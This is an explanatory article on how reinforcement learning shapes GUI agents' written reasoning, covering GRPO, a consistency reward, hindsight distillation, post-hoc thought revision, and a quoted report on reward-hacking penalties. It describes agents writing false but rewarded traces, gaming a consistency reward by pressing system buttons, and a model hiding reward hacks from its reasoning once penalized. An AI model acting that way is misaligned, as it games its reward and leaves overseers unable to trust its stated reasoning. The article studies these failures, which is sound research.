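An agent that clicks the first result and writes that it compared prices may have learned both habits by imitation. Many developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes its own traces. For each recorded step it samples several responses, each consisting of a trace and an action, and a program scores the action against the recording. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the responses to the same step. If they earn rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, response $i$ has the advantage

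$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes all the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Here are four invented responses for step 2 of the 7-Zip task:

| Trace | Action | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Information is in the list, so I'll click it. | Clicks General Information | 1 | +1 |
| The help window is blank, so I'll click to load it. | Clicks General Information | 1 | +1 |
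| General Information is in the list, so I'll click it. | Clicks the entry below | 0 | −1 |
| The topic must be further down, so I'll scroll. | Scrolls | 0 | −1 |

The false sentence about a blank window gains as much as the true one above it. The true sentence gains in the first row and loses in the third, because only the click differs. In general, training raises the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)\, R(a),$$

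where the trace $c$ matters only through the action $a$. If the agent clicks the same spot whatever it writes, every trace earns the same. If the action does depend on the trace, training favours traces that lead to the recorded click, whether or not they are true.

### A reward for agreement

Hu and colleagues add a second reward, for agreement between the thought and the action:

$$r = 0.85\,R_{\text{action}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}}, \qquad R_{\text{cons}} = \frac{s + 1}{2}.$$

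The score $s$ runs from −1 to 1 and is calculated with fixed rules. These rules are used to identify whether the thought plans to click, type, scroll, press a system button or stop, along with details such as the text to type or the direction of a swipe. The score is positive if the action fits the plan, negative if it contradicts it, and about zero if the thought is too vague to check. The reward is therefore 0 for a complete contradiction, about 0.5 for a vague thought and 1 for full agreement.

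Their data include ordinary steps and altered ones, in which they have hidden part of the screen, tampered with it or changed the task. On an altered step the agent should go back, return to the home screen or stop. In one example the task is to open Microsoft Outlook, installing it if necessary, but the Install button is missing from the screen. The table applies the rules to two agents' responses, assuming that clear agreement scores 1 and that the rules read only the thought:

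| | First agent | Agent trained by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | The app isn't installed, so I need to click Install | The Install button is missing |
| Action | Clicks where the button would be | Presses Back |
| Agreement score $s$ | 1 | 0 |
| $R_{\text{cons}}$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $R_{\text{action}}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Total reward | 0.15 | 0.925 |

The first agent gets full marks for consistency even though it clicks a button that doesn't exist. The second gets half marks because its plan to press Back appears in the action sentence rather than in the thought before it. The action reward still gives the second, better response a much higher total score.

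The rules can't check whether a click lands on the element named in the thought, because the details they extract don't include the target. Wrong targets made up more than a third of the mismatches that Qu and colleagues sorted by hand. In Hu and colleagues' own example of a mismatch, two agents using a unit converter both work out that they need to add "00", but one clicks the wrong part of the keypad. The rules would classify both steps as consistent if both thoughts mention clicking, but might classify both as contradictory if they mention typing, because the agents enter digits by clicking the keypad.

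### What the consistency reward changed

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with and without the consistency reward. They also tested a modified GRPO, which adds two imaginary rewards, 0 and 1, to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation. Without these added rewards, a group whose responses all earn the same reward provides no training signal. The modified version also weights each group according to how spread out its rewards are.

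| Training | Contradictory steps | Success on ordinary steps | Success on altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 60.4% | 13.9% |
| Imitation | 27.6% | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with action reward | 26.7% | 66.1% | 76.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with both rewards | 16.3% | 64.4% | 78.3% |
| Imitation, then modified GRPO with action reward | 23.0% | 66.4% | 78.6% |
| Imitation, then modified GRPO with both rewards | 17.2% | 65.6% | 80.2% |

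Ordinary GRPO with only the action reward hardly reduced the contradictions, which is consistent with the argument about unconstrained traces. Adding the consistency reward cut them by about 10 percentage points. The share of thoughts too vague to check also fell, from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, so the agent didn't reduce contradictions by being vaguer.

The same rules set the reward and measured this improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to use the keywords the rules match. The rules also classify 59 percent of the untrained model's steps as contradictory, far more than other methods found in other phone agents, so they may be flagging many harmless differences in wording.

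Success changed much less than consistency. With ordinary GRPO, adding the consistency reward led the agent to succeed on about 10 more of the 677 altered test steps and about 17 fewer of the 954 ordinary ones. With the modified version, it succeeded on 11 more altered steps and 7 fewer ordinary ones. Most of the improvement on altered steps came earlier, from imitating examples of how to handle them. An agent that went through both training stages without such examples succeeded on only 16.8 percent of the altered steps.

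GRPO can magnify the effect of a weight as small as 0.15. Suppose all eight responses in a group take the right action, but one contradicts its thought. That response earns 0.85 and the other seven earn 1. Because GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, the contradictory response gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.4, the same as if consistency were the whole reward. Under the modified version, with Hu and colleagues' settings, the advantages are about −0.1 and +0.4. That may be why the consistency reward reduced contradictions by 5.8 points under the modified version, compared with 10.4 under GRPO.

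When Hu and colleagues rewarded only consistency, success on ordinary steps fell to 5.7 percent. The agent chose the right type of action on 98 percent of altered steps, where the answer is always a system button, but on only 6 percent of ordinary steps. It had evidently learned to press system buttons almost everywhere. A plan to go back is easy to write and carry out, so an agent can be highly consistent without doing anything useful.

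### Using the next screenshot as a teacher

Gated Hindsight Distillation, the method of Li and colleagues, trains the reasoning without a rule for what it should contain. The student, which is the agent in training, sees the task, the history and the current screen, and samples a response $y$. The teacher is the same model with the same parameters, but it also sees the next screenshot $s'$. It doesn't write a response of its own. It reads the student's response, and at each position $j$ it gives the probabilities that it would assign to the next token:

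$$\pi_S^j = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad \pi_T^j = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s', y_{<j}).$$

Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The distance between them is

$$D_j = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S^j \,\|\, m_j) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T^j \,\|\, m_j), \qquad m_j = \tfrac12(\pi_S^j + \pi_T^j),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose the student has written "Soft Wrap is under" and gives Edit a probability of 0.6 and View 0.4. The teacher, which can see the open View menu, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The distance is then 0.19. At positions where the next screenshot makes no difference it is zero, so the correction falls mostly on the words that the next screenshot bears on.

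A gate decides which responses receive this correction:

$$M(y) = \mathbf{1}\{R(y) < 1.45\}\;\mathbf{1}\{\hat a_T \text{ matches } a\}.$$

The first condition requires the student to have failed, on a reward scale that ends at 1.5. The second requires the teacher to recover the recorded action $a$. To get the teacher's action $\hat a_T$, the program takes the teacher's most probable token at every position of the student's response. The full loss is

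$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}\Big[M(y)\sum_j D_j\Big].$$

The gate is more lenient with the student's clicks than with the teacher's. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a student's click keeps a reward of 1.45 if it lands within about 141 units of the recorded point, while each of the teacher's coordinates must be within 20 units. If Edit and View are next to each other, a student that clicks the wrong one may count as successful and get no correction.

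The method raised success on live phone tasks for both models tested:

| Model | Training | AndroidWorld | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Imitation | 46.6% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Imitation, then GRPO | 47.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Imitation, then GRPO with the next screenshot | 52.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Imitation | 59.1% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Imitation, then GRPO | 61.4% | 37.4% |
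| Qwen3-VL-8B | Imitation, then GRPO with the next screenshot | 66.5% | 54.1% |

Only part of the gain comes from showing the teacher the next screenshot. The full method also resamples a batch up to three times to find errors that the teacher can correct. With the smaller model on AndroidWorld, the gate and the resampling raised success from 47.1 to 49.6 percent without the next screenshot, and showing it to the teacher added another 3.2 points.

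Li and colleagues also varied what the larger model's teacher was shown. When the teacher was shown the recorded action, the agent scored 58.6 percent on AndroidWorld, slightly below its score after imitation. Showing the teacher the recorded reasoning as well raised the score to 60.3 percent, and adding the next screenshot raised it to 64.7 percent. Showing only the next screenshot gave the highest score, 66.5 percent. In their explanation, a teacher given the answer can copy it, while one given only the result has to infer what the action did. This supports the suspicion of synthetic reasoning written with the recorded action in view, though here the teacher corrects the student's text instead of writing the trace.

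### Can the agent know what it learns to write?

Even if the student never sees the next screenshot, information from it can still reach the student's reasoning through the teacher. The loss covers the reasoning as well as the action, so the teacher can push the student towards writing "Soft Wrap is under View" when nothing on the student's screen supports it. If Soft Wrap is always in the same menu, the student learns a fact, but if the menu varies, as in the example of the three menus, the student learns to state a guess as a fact.

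The gate can't distinguish these cases because it checks only actions, and it may even favour the second. If three menus are equally likely, the student picks the wrong one two times in three, however much it has trained, while a teacher that is shown the open menu will usually pick the right one. These steps keep passing the gate, whereas steps that depend on a learnable fact stop passing once the student has learned it. Training also pushes a student that writes "Export could be under any of these menus" to drop the hedge, since the teacher is shown where Export is.

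The loss could even weaken the link between words and actions, because the teacher reads the student's own text, including its mistakes. Suppose the student writes that it will open Edit, and then clicks Edit. To pass the gate, the teacher has to prefer a click on View, even though the preceding text ends with a decision to open Edit. The loss then trains the student to click View after that text. It also makes the student less likely to write "Edit", and this may be the larger effect. Li and colleagues measured task success, which can't show which effect is larger.

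### Revising the thought after the action

In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) correct the text while the agent is working, without any training. After an action, a second model receives the thought, the action and the screenshots from before and after, with a mark on the later one. It rewrites the thought and the description of the action to match what happened. In one example, an agent plans to drag a brightness slider to the left but drags it to the right. If the history still records a drag to the left, the agent's next thoughts start from a false premise.

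Their agent, DynamicUI, also selects important frames from a screen recording and gets advice from a reflection module, a separate model that reviews its progress. They tested it on 149 desktop tasks in which something important happens between two screenshots:

| Components added to Qwen3-VL-8B | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 15.1% |
| Frame selection | 17.4% |
| Frame selection and revised thoughts | 17.4% |
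| Frame selection and reflection | 20.8% |
| All three | 22.1% |

Revising the thoughts added 1.3 points, or about two tasks, with the reflection module and made no difference without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that better individual steps have little effect on a long task.

The revision can't make the agent carry out its plan, because the slider has already moved. It gives later steps a record that is more accurate about what happened but less accurate about what the agent intended. Anyone auditing the agent from the revised history would see a plan to drag right followed by a drag to the right and miss the mismatch, so the original thought needs to stay in the log. Training an agent on the revised thoughts would also cause leakage.

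### Changing the words without changing the conduct

When training rewards text, the agent may change the text and go on acting as before. The consistency reward allows this. An agent that already takes the recorded action could lose up to 0.85 of the reward by changing it, so the easiest way to gain the remaining 0.15 is to write a thought that fits the action. Hu and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since contradictions fell by 10 points while success barely changed. But in Cai and colleagues' Pinterest example, training changed the action that followed the same reasoning.

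Google reports a clearer case of a model's words changing without its conduct improving. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) also reached the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

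If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks then rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. The 61 percent drop in vocabulary is much larger than this drop in hacks discussed. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, although this compares only two runs.

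Google's penalty applied to certain statements whether or not they were true, and the model could avoid it by leaving them out. Under Hu and colleagues' consistency reward, leaving out the plan earns 0.5 instead of 1. Honest admissions are not penalized, so an agent that writes "I'll click the usual spot without reading the list" and then does so is fully consistent.

But an agent that writes about the list and then clicks the usual spot out of habit earns the same reward. Neither agent is rewarded for changing its account, so which of the two sentences it writes depends on what it learned to write during imitation. Annotator models explain clicks by what is on the screen, so their traces would rarely, if ever, contain an admission of habit.
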